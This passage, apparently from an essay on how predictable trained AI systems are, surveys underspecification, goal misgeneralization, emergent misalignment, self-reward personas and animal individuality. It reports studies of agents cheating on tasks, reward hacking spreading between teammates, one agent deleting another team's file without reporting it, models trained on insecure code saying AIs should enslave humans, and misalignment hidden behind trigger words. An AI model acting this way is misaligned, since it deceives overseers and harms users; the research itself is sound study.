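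| Seed 2 | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.6 | Scores 0.6, so the filter blocks it |

Both filters label all the old mail correctly, so training on a million more messages of the same kind would not make them agree on job applications. Training on a few correctly labelled job applications would, because it would move both filters' weights towards 1 and 0. Someone who knows the starting weights can predict which filter will block the applicant, but without the seed they can predict only that about half of all copies will, even if they know everything else and assuming the two starting weights come from the same random distribution.

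This is a case of *underspecification*. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on fresh data of the same kind as the training data (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). Underspecification becomes a problem when those models behave differently on other data.

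D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a mismatch between the training data and the real task. In one such mismatch, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training pictures, so the best-scoring model would use them. Every copy should then have similar trouble with unmarked skin, and someone who studied the pictures could foresee it. With underspecification, the copies go wrong in different ways, and someone who studied the data could learn at most that something is undetermined.

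Underspecification can also occur when a model has only two unknown numbers. In a standard epidemic model, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others at the start, and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early in the outbreak, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D, so case counts reveal only this difference. A growth rate of 0.1 per day fits β = 0.2 with D = 10, but it also fits β = 0.6 with D = 2. The share of the population infected at the peak is

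1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD),

which is about 15% for the first pair and 1.5% for the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the starting guess for D determined which forecast their fitting procedure produced, although the simulated data came from exactly this model. Epidemiologists settle the matter with outside information, such as how long patients remain infectious.

### Copies that score alike on the standard test

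McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed the same effect in Google's BERT, a widely used language model. They trained it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and repeated this 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. On the standard test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

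The second test contained sentence pairs on which a shortcut fails. A model can do well on ordinary examples by assuming that one sentence implies another if it contains all the other's words. But "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, the copies scored anywhere from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The standard score did not reveal these differences, because the shortcut rarely fails on ordinary examples.

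Any two copies still agreed on 93.1% of the standard examples on average. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and all were wrong on another 526. Even on the second test, their scores were reasonably consistent in five of the six main categories. Someone who had studied these copies could therefore have predicted most of what a new one would do, but not how it would treat sentences with the same words in a different order.

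*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the finished weights of the same 100 copies. Copies that used grammar lay in separate regions of low loss from those that relied on shared words, so researchers could sort the copies almost perfectly by examining how the loss changes between one copy's weights and another's.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for this pattern in larger systems. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, each with a different random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points between copies. On heavily pixelated pictures, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures gave little indication of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

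On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the copies had nearly the same accuracy, averaging 25.9% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Yet two copies gave different labels to 51% of the pictures, compared with 24.5% for ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object. A new copy's accuracy was therefore much easier to predict here than its label for a particular picture. Copies of a larger classifier trained on much more data disagreed less, on 25% of the ObjectNet pictures and 9% of the ordinary ones.

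D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in medical systems too. They trained ten copies of a system that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies performed similarly on pictures from camera types in their training data but varied more on pictures from a type that was not. They also built 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure, choosing different representatives from groups of closely related gene variants. A predictor's performance on the British people it was designed on was only weakly correlated with its performance on other people (rank correlation 0.135).

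Some apparent differences between copies are only noise from a limited test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 training runs each of a smaller and a larger version of BERT, tested on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. For the smaller version, the standard deviation of the measured error was 0.80 points, but it would fall to an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited test, so a developer would gain almost nothing by picking the best runs. For the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so those copies did differ. Test noise of this size can't explain a range from 0% to 66%.

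### Learning the wrong goal

Ambiguous training data can leave open which goal an agent learns, as well as how a system labels new inputs. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin while avoiding monsters and obstacles. In ordinary levels the coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward throughout training.

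*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested trained agents in levels where the coin was in a different place than in training. The agents often ran past it to the end of the level, skilfully avoiding obstacles. The paper distinguishes this from a failure of skill, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

More data of the same kind did not help. The agent in *CoinRun* (2023) trained on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin on the right. It reached the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent that heads right will touch many coins by accident, so a fairly high score is weak evidence that it has learned to seek them.

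A small amount of variety in training did help. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level later found it anywhere in a level. This is like adding a few job applications to the filter's training mail. The designers could add this variety because they already suspected which two goals the agent might confuse. An open environment may have many such pairs that nobody has thought of.

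In CoinRun, unlike in the BERT experiment, agents trained by three separate groups tended to learn the same wrong goal. The coin was at the end of the training levels, so the data fit both reaching the coin and going right, but the learner's inductive bias favoured going right. Someone who knew this from earlier runs could have predicted the mistake in the next one, but not from the reward alone.

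A toy model from Geodesic shows how a system's starting tendencies could determine how it behaves in new situations after reinforcement learning. The simulated system has three possible motives. One makes it fail its training task. The other two make it succeed equally often, but only one of them also leads to good behaviour outside training. Three runs that began with different mixtures of the two successful motives improved at exactly the same rate, so nobody could have told them apart by their performance on the task. Outside training, only the run that began with more of the good motive behaved well. Geodesic warns that the toy model doesn't prove the same thing happens in language models.

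In another version, honest work earns an average reward of 0.8 because the system can't solve every task, while cheating always earns 1. If cheating is rare at the start, the system first learns to work honestly, but with enough further training it learns to cheat. A forecast of its behaviour would have to account for how long training will last.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In February 2025, researchers reported an unexpected result of training a language model to write insecure code. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) calls it *emergent misalignment*. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no comment pointing it out. As intended, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

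The model also changed in ways that had nothing to do with programming. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it might answer that AIs should enslave humans. It might suggest expired medicines to a user who complained of boredom. Another copy of GPT-4o graded its answers to eight questions chosen to reveal such behaviour and judged 20% of them misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The effect was nearly absent in weaker models, so tests on those models would have given false reassurance about the stronger ones.

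The researchers then varied the training data. Secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intention behind the code matters as well as the code itself. Training on number sequences from a model instructed to be evil also produced misaligned answers, mostly when the questions had the same format as the training data. Some models gave misaligned answers only when a trigger word appeared, so a test without that word would have missed them.

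One explanation is that the same internal features drive many kinds of harmful behaviour. Betley and colleagues cite a study that found a "toxic persona" feature inside a model. Training on insecure code strengthened it, and it then became active in conversations that did not involve code. Other researchers found that they could increase or reduce misaligned answers by adding a fixed pattern to the network's internal activity or subtracting it.

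Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) summarises research on why training a model to be harmful in one narrow task tends to make it harmful in general. A generally harmful model had a lower training loss than one that was harmful only in the narrow task, and small changes to its weights affected it less. If these findings hold, the general solution is easier for training to find.

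Similarly, Anthropic's *persona selection model* holds that a language model learns to imitate a huge range of people and fictional characters as it learns to predict text, and that the assistant users talk to is one of these characters. On this view, further training is partly evidence about which character the assistant is.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how this might fit the experiment. Suppose the assistant starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious and is otherwise conscientious. A malicious character slips a flaw into code 90% of the time, and a conscientious one 5% of the time. Each flawed program multiplies the odds of malice by 18, so after three programs malice is about 85% likely. If the user asked for the flaw, both characters would be about equally likely to supply it, so the odds would hardly change, which agrees with the classroom condition.

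But a merely careless programmer also writes insecure code. If careless characters were ten times as common as malicious ones at the start, the insecure code would mainly be evidence of carelessness, and the expected result would be sloppy answers with no talk of enslaving people. To forecast with the persona selection model, one would have to estimate how likely the language model is to adopt each character before training. Theories of which behaviours RL strengthens also need starting probabilities.

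According to Intelligibberish, a survey registered before the experiments found that AI safety experts failed to predict that training on narrow harmful tasks would cause broader misalignment. Betley and colleagues also write that their first findings surprised researchers in the field. Several groups have now found broad effects with many kinds of data, so people who train a model on a narrow harmful task have reason to check for them. These people know this from past experiments and could not have worked it out from the recipe.

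### Forecasting how one trait affects others

A contest in autumn 2026 tested whether people could make better predictions once they knew that such spillover happens. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes an experiment with 24 behavioural traits, in which researchers trained models to show more or less of one trait and measured how the others changed. Before publishing the results, the researchers invited outsiders to submit either predictions or a written theory, which a language model turned into predictions.

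The score was a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the changes is correct and near 0 if the predictions carry no information. Measurement error limited the best possible score to about 0.85. The outside winner, Quine, scored 0.36, or 0.28 if its many blank entries count as predictions of no change. A theory based on human psychology scored 0.30. The weakest entries scored 0.19, which is clearly above chance, so people can now predict some of the spillover, though not most of it.

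Good behaviour can also spread beyond the situations used in training. OpenAI reported that RL that rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved its models on several other alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce this without OpenAI's data. After 100 training steps, the open model GPT-OSS-20B showed more of the traits in subjects that training had not covered. It also scored better on alignment tests and was harder to corrupt with instructions to play a bad character.

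The same method had much weaker effects on two other open models. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their invented scenarios may not have been good enough to teach those models anything, or that newer models had less room to improve. A developer would want to know which explanation is right before relying on the method. For now, success with one model is only moderate evidence that the same training will have a similar effect on another.

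### Sixty personas from one small model

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, gives an extreme example of divergence between runs. Each run started with Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, which answered the same 2,400 prompts in the same order, mostly questions about itself, its welfare or moral dilemmas. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, without any criteria, and training strengthened the answers with higher rewards. Zhong ran the experiment 30 times with one wording of the reward question and 30 times with another.

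All 60 runs ended up somewhat different. One model produced declarations of love for the universe, another produced declarations of loyalty to the Party, and others produced strings of hyphenated words. One learned to praise its own answer as "a complete and well-structured draft". The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, whereas the trained models gave various identities, including Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China. Most trained models were fairly consistent across questions, so someone who had talked to one for a while could predict its later answers much better than someone who knew only how it had been trained.

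Zhong calls this "mostly a toy project" and did not test which design choices mattered. Many of the trained models claimed to have feelings or to be conscious, which the original model never did. But many also answered "yes" to almost any question, so their claims may mean little. Zhong also reports results without the models that said yes too often.

The set-up probably encouraged the runs to drift apart. If a model happened to try a certain style early and rated it highly, it would use that style more, and the changed model would then rate the next answers. In ordinary RL the grader does not change along with the model, so runs may differ much less. Genetically identical animals raised in the same surroundings can also come to differ.

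Different runs can produce similar results even when the reward leaves the outcome open. In *What am I, if not an AI?*, the researcher rewarded two models for not calling themselves language models and left them free to claim any other identity. Most runs of Mistral 7B produced the same character, a Catholic American woman. Runs of Llama 3.1 8B produced a wider range, mostly working-class people from rural America. After a few runs, one could guess the next Mistral persona quite well, but one would need those earlier runs to know that Mistral was the more predictable model.

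### Cheating rates across models and settings

Models from different developers vary even more widely, though their training recipes differ too. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs on average. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

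Even models from the same company and generation can differ widely. Gray Swan's figure is 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Because companies keep most details of their training secret, outsiders can't trace such a gap to any one choice. They know only that "a large language model trained to act as an agent" describes systems at both ends of the range.

A single model's cheating rate can also change greatly with its situation. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking exercises, with and without instructions to solve them honestly. The strictest instructions, which threatened automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but in four models the instructions increased it.

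*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that an agent's teammates also affect whether it cheats. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When agents moved to a new problem with no record of others' work, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. A low cheating rate when an agent works alone is therefore weak evidence that the same agent, with identical weights, will rarely cheat in a team.

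### When different networks agree

In other cases, there is evidence that separate training runs can arrive at the same result, as with the diffusion models that drew nearly identical pictures. Intelligibberish reports that different runs that produced emergent misalignment also produced the same internal representation of it. If that holds widely, researchers who find this representation in one model could look for it in the next and detect the problem before testing thousands of conversations.

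Systems with similar representations can still behave differently. The two spam filters both represent a message as the presence or absence of two features, and disagree only because they weight those features differently. The 100 copies of BERT all began with the same pretrained network, yet they differed in how they handled word order. To predict behaviour, one needs to know how a network uses its representations.

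Convergence helps most where the data leave only one good answer, or where the learner's bias is strong enough to select the same answer every time. A developer can check for this by training several copies and comparing their answers to new inputs. Frequent disagreement suggests that the recipe doesn't determine the answer and that the next copy could give a different one. Agreement makes the next copy easier to predict, but the shared answer may still be wrong. All 100 copies of BERT failed on the same 526 examples, and a group of CoinRun agents can all run past the coin.

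## Comparisons with animal development and evolution

Biologists can also raise many genetically identical animals and see how far they diverge. A genome resembles a training recipe in that it guides how an animal develops and learns but does not list what the animal will do. Decades of experiments on animals are therefore relevant to how far one can predict behaviour from a design, although animals differ from neural networks in ways that matter for prediction.

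### One genotype, different outcomes

A *genotype* is an animal's set of genes, and the genotype's *norm of reaction* is the range of outcomes it produces in different environments. In many turtle species, for example, eggs hatch as males if they stay cool and as females if they stay warm. Someone who knows this rule still has to know the nest's temperature to predict a hatchling's sex.

Norms of reaction can also cross. Suppose mice of strain A run 2 kilometres a night in a bare cage and 6 in a cage with tunnels and toys, while mice of strain B run 4 in either. A researcher who tests both strains in bare cages will correctly find that B is more active there, but A is more active in cages with toys. Real strains can differ in this way. *Behavior Testing in Rodents* reports that ordinary mice and mice without the gene for the brain chemical neuropeptide Y responded differently to enriched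 cages.

Animals with the same genes in the same surroundings still differ, partly because of *developmental noise*, or chance events in how cells grow, move and connect. Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026), in *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences*, compare this noise to the random seeds used in reinforcement learning. The comparison is reasonable, except that a developer can record a seed and reuse it.

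### Identical animals that became individuals

*New neurons stand out from the crowd*, Science in the Classroom's annotated edition of a 2013 study by Julia Freund and colleagues, describes 40 inbred female mice that lived together for three months in one large enclosure. Each mouse carried a radio tag, and 20 antennas recorded where it went. The researchers calculated each mouse's *roaming entropy*, which is low if the mouse keeps to a few places and high if it spreads its time evenly over the enclosure.

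The variance of the roaming score between mice rose 22-fold from the first quarter of the experiment to the last. Much of this rise occurred because the score was a running total. If every mouse had kept to its own level of roaming, each total would have quadrupled and the variance would have risen 16-fold. Rounding in the published variances, 0.001 and 0.022, could account for the rest. However, *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* describes a later experiment with 38 mice that used a separate average for each period. The differences between mice still grew, because some kept exploring widely while others explored less and less.

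In the 2013 experiment, mice that roamed more widely also had more new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The correlation was 0.46, so roaming accounted for about a fifth of the variation in new neurons, though this does not establish which caused which. *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* (Körholz, Zocher and colleagues, 2018) compared 40 mice in such an enclosure with 40 in standard cages and found that only some traits varied more among the mice in the enclosure.

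Mice that live together influence one another, so living in a group might have caused their differences. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, tested this with Amazon mollies, fish whose offspring are clones of their mother. They raised 31 fish alone from birth, 31 with siblings for the first week and 32 with siblings for four weeks. When the fish were seven weeks old, the researchers put each one in an empty round tank four times and measured how far it swam in five minutes. Lasting differences between individuals accounted for roughly 30% of the variation, and time spent with siblings had no significant effect.

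This percentage also limits how well a record of a fish's behaviour can predict its later behaviour. One trial accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the next (0.3²), and the average of four trials for about 19%. Even the average of an unlimited number of trials would account for only 30%, because the rest is variation between trials of the same fish.

Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, photographed 26 genetically identical fish every three seconds during the day for their first ten weeks. The fish differed consistently in swimming speed on their first day, and these differences predicted their behaviour ten weeks later. All the fish were kept in the same kind of tank, so a forecaster could learn something about an individual from a day of observation that they could not learn from its genes and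 tank.

Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026), in *Born This Way*, observed a norm of reaction and individuality in the same experiment. They raised 107 clones from 13 mothers, some of them in water carrying the scent of a predator. These fish swam more slowly on average and stayed closer to their refuge, but they differed from one another as much as the other fish did. The sources of variation depended on the behaviour:

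| Source of variation | Swimming speed | Time near the refuge |
|---|---|---|
| Which mother the fish had | 66% | 2% |
| Lasting differences between individuals | 6% | 27% |
| Everything else, including changes within a fish | 28% | 71% |

A mother's own speed did not predict her offspring's, so she must have influenced them in some other way, perhaps through hormones. Laskowski and colleagues had found no effect of the mother, but their fish came from only eight mothers. Knowing which brood a fish came from therefore helps predict its speed, but predicting how much it hides requires observing the fish itself.

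Linneweber, Andriatsilavo and colleagues (2020), in *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system*, traced such differences to the development of the visual system. They let fruit flies walk back and forth between two unreachable black stripes. Some flies walked nearly straight and others wandered, and each fly kept walking the same way for days. Inbreeding did not make the flies more alike, and the offspring of straight walkers wandered as much as the offspring of wanderers.

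The cause was a group of neurons that connects the two sides of the visual system and develops partly by chance. According to *What makes each of us unique?*, a review of individuality in animals, the number of these neurons ranges from 22 to 68. Among 103 flies, those whose wiring differed more between left and right walked straighter (the correlation between asymmetry and wandering was −0.67). Silencing the neurons removed this correlation, and covering one eye, which makes vision asymmetric, made flies walk straighter.

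*Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* defines *stochastic individuality* as differences that people cannot predict from measurable variables such as learning or other conditions of development. The fly experiment shows that whether a difference fits this definition can depend on what people measure. Neither genes nor surroundings predict how straight a fly walks, but its finished wiring accounts for about 45% of the variation (0.67²). Similarly, finished weights contain the results of random choices that a training recipe does not specify.

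### What a wiring diagram predicts

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete diagram of their connections in 1986. People still cannot derive the worm's behaviour from the diagram alone. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, which extended the diagram, warned that wiring alone "may not be sufficient" to understand what a nervous system does.

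Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested this directly. In 113 immobilised worms, they used light to activate one neuron at a time and recorded how the others responded. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all pairs in the head. They compared the responses with those of a computer model built from the diagram.

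Pairs with stronger predicted responses did tend to respond more. But the model's R², a measure of fit that is 1 for perfect predictions, was below zero, so predicting the average response for every pair would have worked better. The fit remained poor even after the researchers adjusted the strength of every connection, and whether it excites or inhibits, to match their measurements. One reason is that worm neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no connection with. Mutant worms with a defect in this signalling matched the diagram somewhat better.

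Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues had much more success in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024) by adding knowledge of what a circuit is for. They modelled part of the fruit fly's visual system, with 45,669 neurons and 1.5 million connections. The wiring diagram left 734 numbers unknown, such as how strongly a single contact between two types of cell acts. The researchers set these numbers by training the model to detect motion in videos, without using any recordings from flies.

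They then compared the model with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Experiments had established whether 32 types of cell respond more to brightening or to darkening, and the median prediction of the ten best models was right for all 32. Models with the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers also did well on this test, but they predicted poorly which direction of motion a cell responds to most strongly. Trained models given only the connections between types of cell, not between individual cells, also did poorly. Accurate predictions therefore needed both detailed wiring and training on the task.

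Wiring and task together still did not fully determine behaviour, which is another example of underspecification. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models of the fly brain with the same wiring. One type of motion-sensing cell responded to upward motion in some models, as it does in real flies, to downward motion in others, and to no particular direction in the rest. The average task errors of these three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The correct group did best, but by so little that a single recording from a real fly would be far better evidence of which direction the cell prefers.

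The researchers also tested their method on small artificial networks, for which they knew the right answer. When 10% of the possible connections existed, a diagram of the connections plus the task predicted the activity of individual units with a median correlation of 0.85. When 80% existed, the correlation fell to 0.38. Adding rough estimates of the connection strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 in every case. A developer who has a network's weights knows these strengths exactly.

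More recent work examines how much the exact wiring matters. A model with real wiring might succeed for reasons that have little to do with the details of that wiring, so researchers compare it with scrambled versions. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) uses one comparison network with random connections and another that keeps each neuron's number of connections but changes its partners. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) concludes that, in fly larvae, the number and strength of connections determine the broad response, while the exact wiring determines how inputs travel through the brain.

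One fly's diagram is also a good guide to another fly's brain, but not everywhere. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* reports that strong connections mostly agree between individuals, but that the main neurons of the mushroom body, which flies need for learning about smells, vary widely. Neurons can differ in ways a diagram doesn't show. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) explains that neurons with very different internal properties can behave alike in isolation but respond differently to the same disturbance.

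None of these models predicts what a fly will do next. Lappalainen and colleagues predict how neurons respond to moving images, and this response is only an early step towards the fly's decision to turn or land.

### Replaying evolution

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from nearly identical cells. Each population lives in its own flask and receives the same small amount of glucose every day, in a solution that also contains citrate. *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present. Lenski's laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them later.

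All twelve populations evolved to grow faster than their ancestor. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski reported in 2013 that the populations' average fitness over 50,000 generations follows a power law, much as a language model's loss does. The ability to use citrate appeared far less regularly. By about 31,500 generations, one population had gained it and the other eleven had not. With one success in twelve, the chance of a population gaining the ability by then could plausibly be anything from 0.2% to 38%, so even with twelve copies of a system, we can learn little about how often a rare skill will appear.

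Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) restarted evolution from frozen samples taken at different points in the successful population's history to find out whether its success came from one very rare mutation. No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor or among 9 trillion cells from the first 15,000 generations, but samples from later generations produced them significantly more often. Some mutation must therefore have made the ability to use citrate more likely to evolve by about generation 20,000, more than 10,000 generations before it appeared.

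The ability to use citrate was rare only under Lenski's conditions. In 2016, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich obtained 46 separate citrate-using mutants in far fewer generations by giving bacteria plenty of citrate and little or nothing else to eat. A forecast based on Lenski's twelve flasks would have been wrong for these bacteria, even though the species and the laws of evolution were the same.

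### Animals in open worlds

Lenski's flasks are about as closed as a living environment can be. The neuroscientist Pessoa (2024) argues in *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems* that it may be impossible to describe animals in nature formally at all. His example is an animal that has learned to expect a shock after a light. If researchers keep showing it the light without the shock, it gradually stops freezing in fear. This process is quite predictable in a bare laboratory box, where the animal can do little but freeze. In the wild, it could also flee in many ways, and its choice would depend on its history, its internal state and its surroundings.

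Pessoa also imagines a female hyena facing an adult male lion. An observer can say that she will probably retreat, but in apparently identical encounters she may stay where she is or attack. He concludes that one can speak only of "average behaviors".

Pessoa also suggests that living systems keep creating new states, whereas a standard mathematical model needs a complete list of possible states in advance. For example, some dolphins protect their snouts with sponges while they search the seabed for fish, a habit that a catalogue of known dolphin behaviour would once have omitted.

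Pessoa argues that a modeller can't include everything relevant from the start, because the brain has more than 3,000 types of neuron and nobody knows beforehand which will matter in a new situation. He accepts that programs can learn a system's laws from data, but doubts that this will work for very large problems or help people understand them. He also thinks simplified descriptions fail when small details matter or the environment changes. He acknowledges that his claim is strong and that climate models have had partial success with many interacting factors.

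The argument about new states is weaker for a trained network. A chatbot with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum text length has a finite set of possible inputs and outputs, which its designers could specify in advance, although its environment is still open. Pessoa's argument is also compatible with predictable limits, such as a strong fence that keeps the hyena out of a village.

### Studying artificial agents as individuals

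Govoni and colleagues propose using RL agents to study how individual differences arise. Researchers usually train an agent with several seeds and report the best or the average result, which hides the differences between agents. If half the agents always turn left and half always turn right, the average shows no preference, even though every agent has one.

One mechanism Govoni and colleagues discuss is the *hot stove effect*, in which an agent that has a bad first experience with an option avoids it and so never finds out whether it was just unlucky. A copy of the slot-machine program makes this mistake if it settles on the worse machine after one unlucky play of the better one. They doubt that randomness alone can reliably produce differences as wide as those between animals. They suggest also giving agents conflicting goals, letting them learn at several speeds, and placing them among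 other agents. Their paper is a proposal, so it is not yet known which of these additions would produce animal-like individuals.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, applied methods from animal research to agents in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares. The agents had to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. An agent that died started again in a new landscape. The agents received no reward for exploration itself, but, much like foraging insects, they first made loops out from their starting point and back, and later moved mostly between food patches they had found.

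The researchers had chosen the whole training recipe but did not expect this strategy. They found it by analysing long paths, and the agents' scores would not have revealed it. They could also use the network's internal activity to predict an agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead with high accuracy, so they learned more from access to the network than they would have from watching the agent.

### Where the comparison fails

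Biologists rarely have such access. The worm's wiring diagram omits the strength of many connections and the chemicals that drift between cells, whereas a network's files contain every number that affects its output. The fact that researchers have not derived the worm's behaviour from its wiring is therefore no evidence that a trained network's weights fail to determine its behaviour. It is still hard to draw general conclusions from the weights.

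Models can also be copied exactly, unlike the mice. Each of the 40 mice was unique by the end of the experiment, so the researchers learned only a little about one mouse by studying another. A company can run a million copies of a model with the same weights, and a tester who examines one copy learns about all of them as long as the weights stay frozen.

Training is also much easier to replay than evolution. Lenski's team could restart a population, but the new mutations were different each time. A developer can restart training from any saved point with the same data and seed, and will get the same weights if the hardware does the arithmetic in the same order. They can then change one thing, such as a batch of data, and test whether it caused a behaviour. Bierbach and colleagues suggest that individuality may be an inherently unpredictable outcome of development. A network's training is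 not unpredictable in the same sense, because its chance events are recorded and its update rule is known. However, the developer generally has to run the training to use that record.

The lesson of the crossing norms of reaction does apply to models, because it does not depend on biology. A model that cheats less than another in a quiet test with a single user may cheat more in a busy office. The early differences between fish also have a parallel in training runs that share a recipe, so observing a particular model briefly can be more useful than studying its design further.

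In one respect, animals are easier to predict than networks. A shepherd who buys a young collie can draw on centuries of experience with similar dogs, which have changed slowly and lived in much the same conditions. Turing expected a teacher's predictions to work best for a machine of well-tried design. A new AI model may differ from its predecessor in size, data and training method at once, and people may use it within weeks in settings where no earlier model has been used.

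## Systems that go on learning after release

Some systems keep learning in use. Their weights at release are only a starting point, because their later weights depend on experience they have not yet had. People can still prove some things about such a system in advance, because its update rule stays the same while it learns. For example, engineers have proved that certain controllers will steady a machine with unknown properties, and computer scientists have proved that certain learners will do nearly as well as the best of their advisers, whatever happens.

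### A controller for an unknown machine

*Adaptive control* is the branch of engineering that designs controllers which adjust their own settings while they run. Consider a chemical reaction that gives off heat and speeds up as it gets hotter. Let x be the number of degrees by which the reactor is above its target temperature, x' the rate at which x changes, and u the heating or cooling that the controller applies:

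x' = ax + u.

The number a measures how fast a deviation grows by itself, and the engineers do not know it. The controller cools in proportion to the deviation, so u = −kx. The deviation shrinks if k is greater than a. Since a is unknown, the controller keeps raising k for as long as there is a deviation:

k' = gx²,

where g is a positive number that the designer chooses.

The proof that this works uses a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is never negative and never increases as the system runs. Choose any number k* greater than a, for example a + 1. The controller does not need to know it. Let

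V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2g).

The rate of change of V is

xx' + (k − k*)k'/g = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x² = (a − k*)x² = −x².

V never rises, so x and k stay bounded. V falls at the rate x² and cannot go below zero, so the total of x² over all time is finite. Because x cannot change arbitrarily fast, it cannot keep spiking briefly, so it must go to zero, whatever the value of a.

The proof does not say how hot the reactor gets first. If k starts at zero and x at x₀, the deviation peaks at √(x₀² + a²/g) for any positive a, and k ends at a + √(a² + gx₀²). With g = 1 and a starting deviation of one degree, this gives:

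| a (unknown to the controller) | Largest deviation, in degrees | Final value of k |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

Someone who knows only the controller's code can therefore predict where the temperature will end up, but cannot give a limit it will never cross. That requires an upper bound on *a*, which is a fact about the reactor.

### When the model leaves something out

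Suppose a nearby pipe also heats the reactor at a constant rate d, so that x' = ax + u + d. Now k grows without limit. If k levelled off, x would go to zero by the same reasoning as before. The cooling would then go to zero too, and the pipe would heat the reactor again. Instead, x settles near d/(k − a), which keeps k rising roughly in proportion to the cube root of time.

In the equation, the growth of k does no harm and even makes the deviation smaller. But real equipment takes time to respond. Suppose the valve and the cooling jacket each respond with a lag of three seconds, a is 1 per minute, the pipe adds one degree per minute, and g = 1. The reactor is then stable only while k is below about 36, and k reaches that value in about ten days. By then the deviation is less than 0.03 degrees, so the temperature record looks excellent. After that, each correction arrives too late, and the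 temperature swings back and forth by a growing amount. The controller cannot recover, because its rule never lowers k.

*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983, an early version of a 1985 paper) showed that the adaptive controllers of the time had this weakness. Theorists had recently proved those controllers stable, but the proofs assumed that engineers knew the basic form of the machine's equations. Rohrs and colleagues simulated a machine with a simple slow response, which the controller was designed for, and a fast response that the design ignored. They then added a small oscillation to the output.

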